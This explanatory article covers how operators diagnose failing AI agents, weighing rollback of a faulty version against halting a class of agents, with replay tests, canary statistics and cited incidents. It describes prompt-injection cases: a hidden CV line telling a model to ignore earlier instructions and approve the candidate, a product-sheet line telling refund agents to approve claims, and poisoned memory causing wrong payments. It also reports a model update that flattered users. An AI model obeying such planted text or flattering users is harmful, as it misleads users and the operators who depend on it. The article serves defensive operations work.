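# Stopping a failing AI agent: rolling back a faulty change or halting a class of agents

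## AI agents, regressions and their possible sources

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and often a memory, so that it acts as well as answers. When an agent in service starts to work badly, its operator (the organisation that runs it) can return it to an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback, or stop every agent of that kind. A rollback disrupts little work, and it fixes the problem when the operator's own change caused it. It usually does little when the problem comes from something the agent reads, because the earlier version will read the same thing. Stopping all the agents works in both cases, but they do no work while they are stopped.

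### What an agent consists of

In each turn of the loop, the model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. A run is one pass through a task from start to end.

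An agent has several parts besides the model. The system prompt is standing text from the developer that describes the job and comes before the model's other input. Tools are functions the model may call, such as a database search or a payment. Settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Memory holds what the agent has kept from earlier steps or runs. Retrieved documents are texts that the software looks up for the task and adds to the model's input.

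A version number usually covers only some of this. *Configuration bundles*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, describes a fixed snapshot of an agent's prompts, model identifiers and tool descriptions. Every update creates a new snapshot, and the operator can change how the agent responds without editing its code. Memory and documents are mostly stored elsewhere, and they change as the agent works.

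So each part can change while the others stay put. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a clear case from March and April 2026, when users of the company's coding agent complained that it had got worse. Engineers eventually found three separate changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to cut long waits.
- On 26 March it shipped code that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent carried on working with less and less record of why it had chosen to do what it was doing.
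- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies.

The three changes affected a setting, the handling of short-term memory, and the prompt. They did not affect the interface that other companies use to call the same models. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, and their combined effect looked like one broad, erratic decline.

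### The refund agents

In an invented example, a retailer uses AI agents to decide refund requests, at 20,000 runs a day. An agent reads the customer's message and the order, looks up suppliers' documents (return terms, product sheets, recall notices), consults a memory of earlier cases, and then pays, declines or passes the request to staff. The retailer is partway through replacing version 41 of the agent with version 42. Its engineers control the switch with a staged-rollout flag, a setting the software reads while running to determine which share of runs gets the new version. The small first share is called the canary, and engineers compare its results with the old version's before they raise the share. During the rollout, wrong refunds begin to rise.

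Version 42 is the obvious possible cause of the regression, but there are others. New supplier documents arrive every day, the agent's memory grows with every run, and another company hosts the model and could change it.

The retailer may be seeing a regression, meaning a measurable worsening of an agent's behaviour against an earlier baseline. Identifying a regression requires a measure that can detect the fault, and operators often lack one. The line that Anthropic added to its system prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they ran a broader set after the complaints. For the refund agents, a reasonable measure would be the share of sampled refunds that a human auditor judges wrong, with the weeks before the rise as the baseline.

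A rollback returns runs to an earlier version, here from 42 to 41. The previous version isn't always the right target. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends that a team explicitly mark one version as known-good, since the previous one may have gone live only an hour ago and not yet proved stable. For an agent with a memory, a known-good state consists of a version and the memory and data it used, all from before the failure began. Version 41 is not in a known-good state if it runs on a memory that was corrupted last Tuesday.

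An agent class is the set of all agents that share a template, a set of permissions or an input source, grouped so that the operator can stop them together. If the retailer suspects the template, the class is the refund agents, but if it suspects the supplier documents, the class is every agent that reads them, which may include the ones that answer product questions. A class halt stops every agent in one class, cancels their queued work and removes their permission to call tools. Scoping means finding which runs, records, users and systems the failure affected, such as which customers received wrong refunds and which memory entries the bad runs left behind.

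### Where a failure can come from

An apparent regression usually has one of five sources, but it may also be that nothing new has happened. These cases can look identical on a chart of wrong refunds. Engineers tell them apart with tests such as replay, in which they rerun recorded inputs with simulated tools to see whether the failure recurs.

**A deployed change** is any new version of the model, prompt, tools, settings or code that the operator puts into service, such as version 42. Small edits count too, and AWS lists treating a prompt change as low-risk because no code has changed among common mistakes. Testing before release doesn't reliably catch the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. Most of the company's offline tests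 and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. When a deployed change causes the failure, the operator has to stop using the new version.

**A supplier change** comes from the provider of a model or tool, not from the firms whose goods the retailer sells. The operator deployed nothing and may not have been told. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a model service can have normal uptime and speed while its weights, caching, routing or hardware change behind the same address.

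Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a regression caused by a routing error. From 5 August 2025, the error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so a customer whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Customers could not fix the error, but some could have avoided most of it by using Amazon's hosting service, where the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%.

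It is harder to establish how often suppliers change their services, because they rarely announce it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter every hour to 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which software calls a model) for more than four months. They tracked the probabilities that each model assigned to its next token, the word or word fragment it would produce. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers, or a little under one per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method works only on services that reveal these probabilities, and it can't tell a harmless hardware swap from a new model. Still, an operator whose agents depend on a hosted model should expect such changes. If a change makes the agents fail, their calls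 to the changed service have to stop until the provider reverses the change or the operator moves to another model or host.

**Poisoned data** is stored or training content that someone has altered so that agents which later use it misbehave. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "data poisoning" only for attacks on training data, but agents need the wider sense because they also draw on document stores and their own memory. Dehghantanha sorts attacks by how long they persist, which affects how to stop them. An instruction in a prompt lasts for a session, while an altered document index or memory keeps its effect across sessions. If someone edits a product sheet in the retailer's document store so that the return period reads 300 days instead of 30, versions 41 and 42 will both pay late claims. An honest typing error would have the same effect. In either case, the retailer has to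 stop every agent, whatever its version, from using the altered records.

**Injected instructions** reach an agent through prompt injection, in which the agent reads text as material for its task but obeys it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. The model may do so because it predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no separate category for data. In the refund case, the product sheet might contain a hidden line telling any refund assistant to approve claims on this item without checking the order. Stopping the failure requires blocking delivery of that text to agents and halting any action by agents that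 have already read it.

Here, "hostile input" means both poisoned data and injected instructions. The distinction between them is not always clear in practice. If a refund agent copies a hidden instruction from a product sheet into its memory, the injected instruction becomes poisoned data, and the agent will read it in later runs without opening the sheet.

**Harmless drift in what users ask** can raise the error count even when the agent hasn't got worse. Suppose the refund agents get 1% of ordinary returns wrong and 5% of gift returns without a receipt. If these gift returns make up 10% of requests, the overall error rate is 1.4%, or 280 wrong decisions a day. If their share rises to 40% after the holidays, the rate becomes 2.6%, or 520 a day, although the agents are as accurate as before on both kinds of return. The agents don't have to be stopped, though perhaps they should no longer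 handle gift returns.

**An agent may also misbehave with no new change and no hostile input.** Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can go well once and badly the next time. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on several Claude models, and some identical prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another. The study was small and done by hand through a web page, so it is evidence that the effect exists but not a reliable measure of its size. Randomness can also be hard to tell apart from a change to the model. One database function passed all its tests on one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspected a silent change by the supplier, but they also list randomness among the possible explanations for drift in general.

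If an agent runs 20,000 times a day and has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a particular mistake on each run, it would make that mistake about 20 times a day. By luck alone, the daily count would usually fall between about 11 and 29, so a high count within that range is little evidence that the agent has got worse. If the mistake is serious enough that 20 a day is too many, there may be no better version to return to and no bad document to delete. In that case, the agent must be prevented from taking that action unchecked.

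### Containment and repair

Containment is stopping the harm, while repair is when the operator or the supplier removes the cause. They often happen at different times, and sometimes different people do them.

By Sunday 27 April 2025 it was clear that OpenAI's flattering model was a problem. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the flattery but left the faulty model in service. On Monday engineers began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The company then took on the slower work of finding out why the training had gone wrong and adding tests for flattery.

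Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), writing as security consultants in *When the Playbook Breaks*, make the same distinction between containment and what they call eradication, which they leave to a later phase. They stress the ability to cut an agent off from one connected system within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. The retailer could do this by withdrawing the payment tool. The agents would still read requests and draft decisions for staff to check. Wrong refunds would no longer go out automatically, but the cause of the wrong decisions would remain.

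An effective containment measure can also hide the cause of a fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely next token. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but removing it exposed a deeper bug.

There may be no complete fix for injected instructions. NIST compares the weakness to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous, because databases have a full technical fix for that attack and language models probably never will. The retailer can delete the hidden line from the product sheet, but it can't ensure that its agents will ignore the next one, so the repair must also permanently limit what a refund agent may do without approval.

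Rolling back to version 41 both contains the failure and takes its cause out of service if version 42 is at fault, but probably does neither if the cause is the product sheet. Halting the class of agents would contain the failure in either case, but the altered sheet would still be in the store when the agents restarted.

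## Telling a faulty change from a hostile input

The retailer's choice between a rollback and a class halt depends on whether version 42 or something the agents read is causing the wrong refunds. Its engineers can check the production records for signs of either cause within minutes. They can then run a replay test, which takes longer but is much less likely to point to the wrong cause.

### Signs in the production records

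Engineers usually check first whether the failure began when the rollout did. If wrong refunds started to rise an hour after version 42 went live, and rose again each time the rollout expanded, version 42 is a likely cause. Large operators automate this check. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a service at Microsoft's Azure cloud that compares the time and place of each fault signal with those of every rollout in progress.

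Timing is misleading when a faulty change has no effect until something later triggers it. On 29 May 2025, Google released new quota-checking code one region at a time, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*. The rollout finished without trouble because nothing had yet triggered the faulty part. On 12 June, according to Google's report (quoted in Willison, 2025), a policy with blank fields entered the company's databases, copies reached every region within seconds, and the code crashed everywhere. An engineer relying on timing would have investigated that morning's policy and ruled out the code released two weeks earlier.

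A team that relies on timing can also blame the wrong change. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right team on Monday, after an edit to its prompt, and 71% on Wednesday, after the model provider has silently updated the model. The team would suspect its own edit. For the refund agents, a misleading coincidence is almost guaranteed, because supplier documents arrive every day and some will always have arrived just before the trouble began.

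During a rollout both versions are in service, so engineers can also compare their error rates. If version 42 gets many more refunds wrong than version 41, the change is the likely cause. If the two do equally badly, the cause is probably something they share. The comparison is only fair if both versions get the same kinds of request. Suppose the retailer starts version 42 in Ireland, where half of all refund requests concern a product whose sheet someone has altered, while elsewhere only 5% do. If each version gets 1% of ordinary requests wrong and 12% of those that involve the altered sheet, version 42 will show 6.5% wrong refunds and version 41 about 1.6%, even though they handle each kind of request equally well. Assigning requests to versions at random removes this problem.

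Random assignment doesn't help if the versions affect each other. When version 42 writes bad entries to a shared memory, version 41 starts making the same mistakes and the gap between their error rates closes.

Engineers can also look for something the failing runs have in common, such as a document, a sender, a tool or a memory entry. They have to compare failing runs with successful ones. Nearly every refund run reads the retailer's returns policy, so finding it in nearly every failing run isn't evidence that it caused the failures. A product sheet that appears in 60% of failing runs and 2% of successful ones is worth investigating.

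Even then, a shared item may only trigger a fault that a change introduced. For example, the bug that kept clearing old reasoning in Anthropic's coding agent affected only sessions that had been left idle, but a deployed change caused it. Similarly, if version 42 misread tables, all its failures might involve the one supplier that puts return terms in a table.

Hostile input can also be the cause even when the failing runs share no single item. An agent that reads a poisoned memory entry may write its content into new entries, so two wrong refunds could come from two different entries. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through agent memory, therefore counts sessions that retrieve the original poisoned entry separately from those that retrieve only entries to which the poison has spread.

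The records may also be too incomplete to show what the runs shared. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which a research agent got one task wrong and others right. The analyst considers three explanations: the model made something up, someone manipulated the web pages it read, or someone poisoned its document store. The agent's log rules out the first two. But it doesn't record the function calls that loaded the documents, so the analyst can't use it to find the poisoned file. The poisoning may also have happened in an earlier run or outside the application, and then the failing run's log wouldn't show it.

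### The replay test

All these signs are correlations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from the record of a finished run whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the agent to a saved point, change only the suspected factor, and let the agent continue. Having a language model read the record instead is unreliable. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark on which the best method of this kind identified the step that caused the failure only about 14% of the time.

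The retailer suspects two factors, so it needs four groups of replays. Its engineers take 200 recorded requests that don't involve the suspect material and 200 that do, and run each set on both version 41 and version 42, for a total of 800 replays. A simulated payment tool records the amount and returns the usual confirmation without paying anyone. Someone then marks each decision right or wrong, preferably by fixed rules, since Shah warns that using a model as the judge adds noise.

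Engineers should choose the suspect requests by what they contain, regardless of outcome. If they pick requests that failed, the set will be full of gift returns without a receipt, which the agents have always handled poorly, and both versions will do badly on it.

A cleaner design uses the same 200 requests throughout and changes only the suspect document, giving the agent either the current product sheet or the last copy from before the trouble. Shah's software supports both halves of this comparison, since it can replace a tool's output and swap the model from a given step onward. Deleting the sheet would make the comparison worse because the agent needs the facts in it. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, applies the same reasoning to single tool calls. Its baseline is what the agent would do if the text it had read still supplied evidence for the task but could no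 longer direct its actions.

Engineers also have to decide which steps to replay from the record and which to run again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run, then replays some from the record and runs the others live with new code. Chawla and Koul tried it on six recorded failures, including a refund whose amount was taken from the order number. In all six, the faulty code failed their tests and the corrected code passed. When they replayed every step from the record, both versions failed because the corrected code never ran. The cases were small, Chawla and Koul wrote the faults and fixes themselves, and a simple stand-in replaced the model. The result is therefore evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't indicate how often the tool would catch a fault in service.

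For the refund agents, the order details and product sheets should come from the record, while the model, the prompt and the version's own code run live. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this "mock replay" and proposes running it over batches of real past investigations. If version 42 looks up something that version 41 never requested, the record has no answer. Chronicle stops with an error if a step served from the record occurs more or fewer times than it did originally. The engineers then need a saved copy of the document store to supply the missing item.

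### Three patterns of failure rates

Suppose wrong decisions normally make up 1% of the total and the failure raises this to 12%. The replays could then give any of these patterns:

| What causes the failure | Version 41, ordinary input | Version 42, ordinary input | Version 41, suspect input | Version 42, suspect input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change | 1% | 12% | 1% | 12% | 0 |
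| The input | 1% | 1% | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Both together | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% | 11 points |

A faulty change makes version 42 do badly whatever it reads, while a hostile input makes both versions do badly when they read it. Some failures require both. For instance, version 42's prompt might tell the agent to follow suppliers' handling notes, and one product sheet might have a false note hidden in it. Version 41 would ignore the note, but version 42 would follow it, having done no harm until it read one.

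The interaction measures how much worse the two factors are together than their separate effects would predict. It is the last rate minus the two middle ones plus the first:

interaction = (42, suspect) − (42, ordinary) − (41, suspect) + (41, ordinary)

This gives 12 − 12 − 1 + 1 = 0 for a faulty change, 12 − 1 − 12 + 1 = 0 for a hostile input, and 12 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 11 for a failure that needs both.

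A team might replay only the suspect requests on the two versions. It would get 1% and 12% whether the change alone was at fault or the failure needed both the change and the bad input. If the failure needed both, rolling back would stop the errors but leave the hidden note in the store, where a later version might obey it. If the team tested only version 42, it would get the same two numbers from a bad input alone as from a failure that needed both.

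Each measured rate varies a little by chance. The standard error measures this variation and is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p measured over n independent replays. With 200 replays, it is 0.7 percentage points for a rate of 1% and 2.3 points for a rate of 12%. To get the standard error of the interaction, engineers square the four standard errors, add them and take the square root. When the failure needs both factors, one rate is 12% and the other three are 1%, so the result is √(2.3² + 3 × 0.7²), or about 2.6 points. An interaction of 11 points is therefore more than four standard errors from zero.

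When only one factor is at fault, two of the four rates are 12% and the standard error of the interaction rises to 3.4 points. The measured interaction should then fall within about 7 points of zero 95% of the time. An interaction of 11 points would rarely occur by chance, so 200 replays per cell are enough to distinguish these patterns.

They wouldn't be enough to detect a subtler failure. If the two factors together raised the rate only from 1% to 3%, the retailer would need about 1,300 replays a cell to put the interaction three standard errors from zero. Fifty replays a cell would be too few even for the large effect, because 11 points would be only about two standard errors.

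The formula is also less accurate when failures are rare, and 1% of 200 is only two failures. Shah uses Wilson intervals, which are more accurate with small counts. The 95% interval is 0.3% to 3.6% for two failures in 200 and 8.2% to 17.2% for 24, so the intervals still don't overlap. Replaying ten requests twenty times each and treating them as 200 independent cases would be a more serious mistake, because the result would mostly reflect the peculiarities of those ten requests.

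The engineers have to compare rates because a single replay is weak evidence. Shah notes that hosted models' outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because a provider processes many customers' requests together. One of the bugs Anthropic found in 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Two other results call for a different response. If all four groups fail at 12%, the cause is probably something every replay shares, such as a change by the model's supplier. If all four stay at 1%, the replay has not reproduced the failure. Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026, when neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use at first reproduced what customers were reporting. An unrelated change to how the product displayed the model's reasoning suppressed one of the bugs in most command-line sessions,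 so engineers missed it even when testing the public build.

A sensible precaution is to replay some recent production runs unchanged and check that they fail about as often as they did in service. *ReplayRCA* (2026) builds such a control into every test. Whenever it replaces one of an agent's actions, it also replays the original action from the same point, with five continuations of each, and counts only the difference. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds that current testing frameworks, by contrast, give limited support for controlling or replaying the random parts of a run.

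Replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original run, so comparing them with one another is not an adequate substitute for comparing them with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points, with its tools set to fail at random. Copies restored from the same saved state agreed with each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when the tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the position of the random-number generator, and the mismatch disappeared once they included it. The experiment used a fixed script instead of a model, and the final outcome of the task never changed, so it does not show how much such omissions would matter for real agents.

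### Freezing memory and documents

For the refund agents, engineers are most likely to omit the memory and document store. Suppose an attacker poisoned the memory on Tuesday, and the engineers let their replays read the live copy. Version 41 will fail on ordinary requests because they now retrieve poisoned entries. If every request retrieves one, all four groups will show 12% and the engineers will learn nothing about either version from the test. An engineer who had expected version 41 to be safe might wrongly conclude that it already had the fault.

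The state of the store is therefore a third factor that engineers have to control, along with the version and the input. They can run the four groups on a snapshot from before the failure and again on a current one, which doubles the work to 1,600 replays. If ordinary requests fail on both versions with the current snapshot and on neither with the old one, the poison is in the store. If the retailer wants a quicker answer, it can run only version 41 on ordinary requests with each snapshot. This takes 400 replays and shows whether returning to version 41 would be enough.

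Each replay also needs its own fresh copy of the snapshot. Refund agents write to memory as they work, so replaying a poisoned request could contaminate the ordinary requests that follow. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *MemSecBench*, a study of 310 attack cases on 24 agent configurations. They let an agent encounter and store the malicious content, then made independent copies of the poisoned memory. They used one copy to test whether the agent would do harm in a later task and another to test whether it could clean up the memory.

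Malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of the cases, and in 50.3% it went on to cause the harm the researchers had defined for that case. Both figures apply only when the attacker has already got the content in front of the agent, so they do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary service. But they make it unsafe to assume that a poisoned document stops doing damage once the agent is no longer reading it.

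One of the paper's examples shows how a replay without the right memory would go wrong. On 30 May, an agent reviews a PDF containing an attacker's payment instruction, which is valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details but not the expiry date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account. The July run never opens the PDF, so a replay of that run with an empty memory would probably pass on any version of the agent.

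State can matter even without an attack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the benchmark *ChainSWE*, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they started from the code their earlier work had left.

The version and the store can also change together. If version 42 came with a new prompt and a rebuilt document index, comparing it with version 41 won't show whether the prompt or the index caused the failure. The engineers would have to run version 41 on the new index and version 42 on the old one.

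### Moving from a first guess

Until the replays finish, the retailer has to work from probabilities. Engineers traditionally suspect a change first, and past outages support this. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* uses thousands of incident reports to list what triggered the company's outages from 2010 to 2017. New software releases triggered 37% and configuration changes 31%, so the company's own changes triggered 68% in total. Shifts in user behaviour triggered 9%, and changes by service providers 5%.

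Subbu (2019) reported lower figures, attributing about 35% of the impact of incidents in 2018 to changes, and about 50% in a later analysis. Both sources describe conventional software from before language-model agents were in use, and Google's list of eight triggers has no entry for attacks. The two sources are weak evidence about agents that read documents written by strangers, but they make it reasonable to start with a 70% probability that a change caused the failure.

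Suppose, then, that the retailer gives a faulty change 70% and a hostile input 30%. Its engineers find that wrong refunds are equally common on versions 41 and 42. They judge that this would happen only 5% of the time if the change were at fault, since a bad version rarely harms the other one. If a hostile input were at fault they would expect it 60% of the time, allowing for the chance that one version resists the input better. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood and then takes the change's share of the total:

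0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.035 / 0.215 ≈ 0.16

A single observation has cut the probability of a faulty change from 70% to 16%. If the starting probability were 35%, Subbu's lower figure, it would fall to about 4%, and if it were 90%, it would fall to 43%.

The result depends at least as much on the 5%, which is a judgement about how the system is built. If both versions write to one memory, a faulty version 42 can make version 41 fail too, and 20% might be a better estimate. The probability of a faulty change would then be 44%, and the retailer would know much less than it thought. The calculation also leaves out other possible causes. A change by the model's supplier would usually affect both versions equally, so some of the remaining 84% should be assigned to that cause.

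Replaying the suspect requests can change the estimate much more. If version 41's true failure rate on them were 1%, 200 replays would almost never produce 24 failures. After such a result, the main remaining doubt is whether the replays matched production.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies' sites, shows how easily experienced engineers can mistake their own change for an attack, although it didn't involve language-model agents. Cloudflare (2025) recounts that the company changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A query on that database built a file listing the features that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated traffic. The file normally listed about 60 features, but after the change the query returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file past the software's limit of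 200. The software that routes traffic crashed when it read the file, and by 11:28 customers' sites were showing errors.

The whole network then repeatedly recovered for a while and failed again. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and engineers were still rolling out the permissions change across the database. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions. An internal fault does not usually come and go, and the team at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence, and this led some of the team to think that an attacker was targeting both. In the internal chat, engineers worried that this was the latest in a recent run of very large attacks that flood a network with traffic.

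The symptoms were also misleading because they differed between two versions of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request. Cloudflare was moving customers from the old version to the new one, and both were reading the same bad file. Customers on the new version got error pages. Those on the old version saw no errors, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. An engineer who counted only error pages would have blamed the new proxy.

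At 13:05 engineers switched two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy. This reduced the damage but didn't end it, because the earlier version read the file too. By 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors, they were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing and distributing new copies of the file and finished testing an older copy. They had the good copy in place worldwide by 14:30, and most traffic recovered. The remaining services took until 17:06 to recover.

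## Staged-rollout flags and rolling back a faulty change

If the evidence points to version 42, the retailer will want its refund runs back on version 41 within minutes. It can do this only if it has kept version 41 ready to run and its engineers can switch versions by changing a setting, called a staged-rollout flag, without releasing new software. The flag also gives the retailer a chance to notice the fault while version 42 handles few requests, though the chance is lower than one might expect when the canary (the share of requests sent to the new version) is small.

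### How a flag works

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, divides the mechanism into two parts. A toggle point is a place where the program can take either of two paths. A toggle router is the code that picks the path, using a configuration that engineers can edit while the program runs. For the refund agents, the toggle point comes at the start of each run, when the software loads the prompt, model and tools of either version 41 or version 42.

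To choose which version each customer gets, Hodgson suggests using the remainder when the user's ID is divided by some number. The retailer could turn each customer's ID into a number from 0 to 99 and use version 42 if that number is below the rollout percentage. At 1%, only customers with the number 0 get version 42. At 5%, customers with the numbers 0 to 4 get it, so those who already had it keep it. The formula should mix the rollout's name into the ID so that the same 1% of customers don't try out every new release.

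A customer should also stay on one version throughout a conversation. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of engineering advice, notes that the new version's reply can change what the user sends next. If the old version then handles that message, its results partly reflect the new version's behaviour. For example, version 42 might ask for a photo of a label, and version 41 would then receive a photo it hadn't requested.

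The software should keep each conversation on its assigned version but check before every turn and every tool call that the version is still allowed. Reading the flag only once, at the start, is an easier way to keep a conversation on one version. However, AI Engineer's conference talk *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026) lists this among the ways flags fail, because a conversation already under way would continue on the bad version after engineers had turned the flag back. If version 42 is no longer allowed, version 41 could take over, but it would have to continue a conversation in which version 42 may already have promised a refund, so passing those cases to staff is safer. Any agents that the refund agent starts need the same check, since a child agent that calls its tools directly would bypass the flag.

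Each run's record also has to identify the version that handled it, in more detail than "version 42". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the exact model, prompt, policy and tool wrappers (the code around each tool). *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model identifier fixed and logging it with every decision. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers at the bank Nubank give separate version numbers to an agent's instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory. With records like these, an engineer could discover that failing runs from different releases all used the same routine.

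Unless the record includes the version, a fault in the canary is very hard to detect. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate. A fault in the refund agents would be even harder to detect. If version 42 gets 3% of its 200 daily decisions wrong and version 41 gets 1% of the other 19,800 wrong, the total is 204 wrong decisions instead of the usual 200, an increase well within the total's standard deviation of about 14.

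If the canary's results are good, engineers raise its percentage of traffic. AWS recommends starting at 5–10%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the same range for prompt changes and suggests watching for 24 to 48 hours. Google advises using several stages, with a small first one in which engineers look only for unmistakable signs of failure, such as crashes. It also strongly advises running one canary at a time so that their effects don't mix. Following all this advice is slow for a team that edits its prompts daily, since four stages of 48 hours take eight days.

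To roll back, engineers set the percentage to zero, and every new run loads version 41. AWS recommends that a rollback take less than five minutes and start either when a person approves it or automatically when a quality measure crosses a threshold, and that the team practise it every quarter. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* also suggests triggering a rollback on purpose while testing the release process. A flag with two settings can return only to the other version, so if the team has marked version 40 as known-good because version 41 went live only yesterday, it needs version 40 ready to run as well.

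### What a canary of 200 runs can detect

Agents' results vary even when nobody has changed anything, and *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that engineers have to separate true regressions from this variation. The size of the canary limits how well they can do this.

A 1% canary of 20,000 daily runs covers 200 runs a day. Suppose auditors check all of them, the usual failure rate is 1%, and version 42 has raised it to 3%. The canary would then average six failures a day instead of two. The retailer sets an alarm at five failures a day.

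The probability of exactly k failures in n independent runs, each with failure rate p, is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for five or more failures gives a probability of 72% when the failure rate is 3% and 5% when it is 1%. So on any one day, the alarm would have a 28% chance of missing the fault and about a 5% chance of stopping a harmless release.

A larger canary does much better. In this table, each alarm level gives a false alarm on about 5% of days:

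| Canary share | Runs a day | Alarm level | Chance of catching a rise to 3% | Chance of catching a rise to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 5 failures | 72% | 18% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 16 failures | over 99% | 43% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 28 failures | over 99% | 67% |

A larger canary exposes more customers to the fault. At a 3% failure rate, the 1% canary produces four extra wrong decisions a day and the 5% canary produces 20. The 5% canary also requires auditing 1,000 decisions a day. For refunds of ordinary size, it still seems the better choice, because the fault will often go undetected in the 1% canary and reach everybody.

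The retailer could instead keep the 1% canary and wait. Over two days, the same daily alarm would catch the rise to 3% about 92% of the time, but its false-alarm rate would grow to 10%, and to 23% over five days. Engineers should therefore decide in advance how many runs they will collect and how often they will check the results. They also need to state the threshold precisely. AI Engineer suggests blocking a release if the canary's error rate rises more than 2% over the baseline. From a baseline of 1%, that could mean a limit of 3% or 1.02%. Detecting a rise to 1.02% with the usual reliability (an 80% chance of catching it and a 5% chance of a false alarm) would take about 1.5 million canary runs, more than two months of the retailer's entire traffic.

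The fixed 1% baseline is a simplification. Google considers before-and-after comparisons risky because so much else changes over time. In the weeks after the holidays, for example, a harmless version 42 would look worse than version 41 did in November. Comparing the two versions on the same days is better, but even that can mislead when the incoming data are shifting. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that the shift may already have corrupted the new version. This could happen to the refund agents if version 42's prompt included example decisions from a week when the agents were already making mistakes.

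A comparison with the previous version also misses slow decline. If each of ten releases raises the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, most will probably pass the canary stage, and the rate will end up at 3%. To address this, Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes testing the most important abilities against a fixed reference version. His framework is mathematical and he has not tried it on a real agent, but the retailer could easily keep version 41 as a reference for the next few releases.

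Canaries are close to useless against rare hostile input. Suppose one run in 10,000 reads a poisoned product sheet. The chance that it appears at least once among 200 canary runs is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

The chance that at least one of the 20,000 daily runs reads the sheet is 86%. A 10% canary would read it on only 18% of days, and would then probably record a single failure, far below the alarm level. Comparing versions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because version 41 reads the same sheets.

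### Finding one change among several

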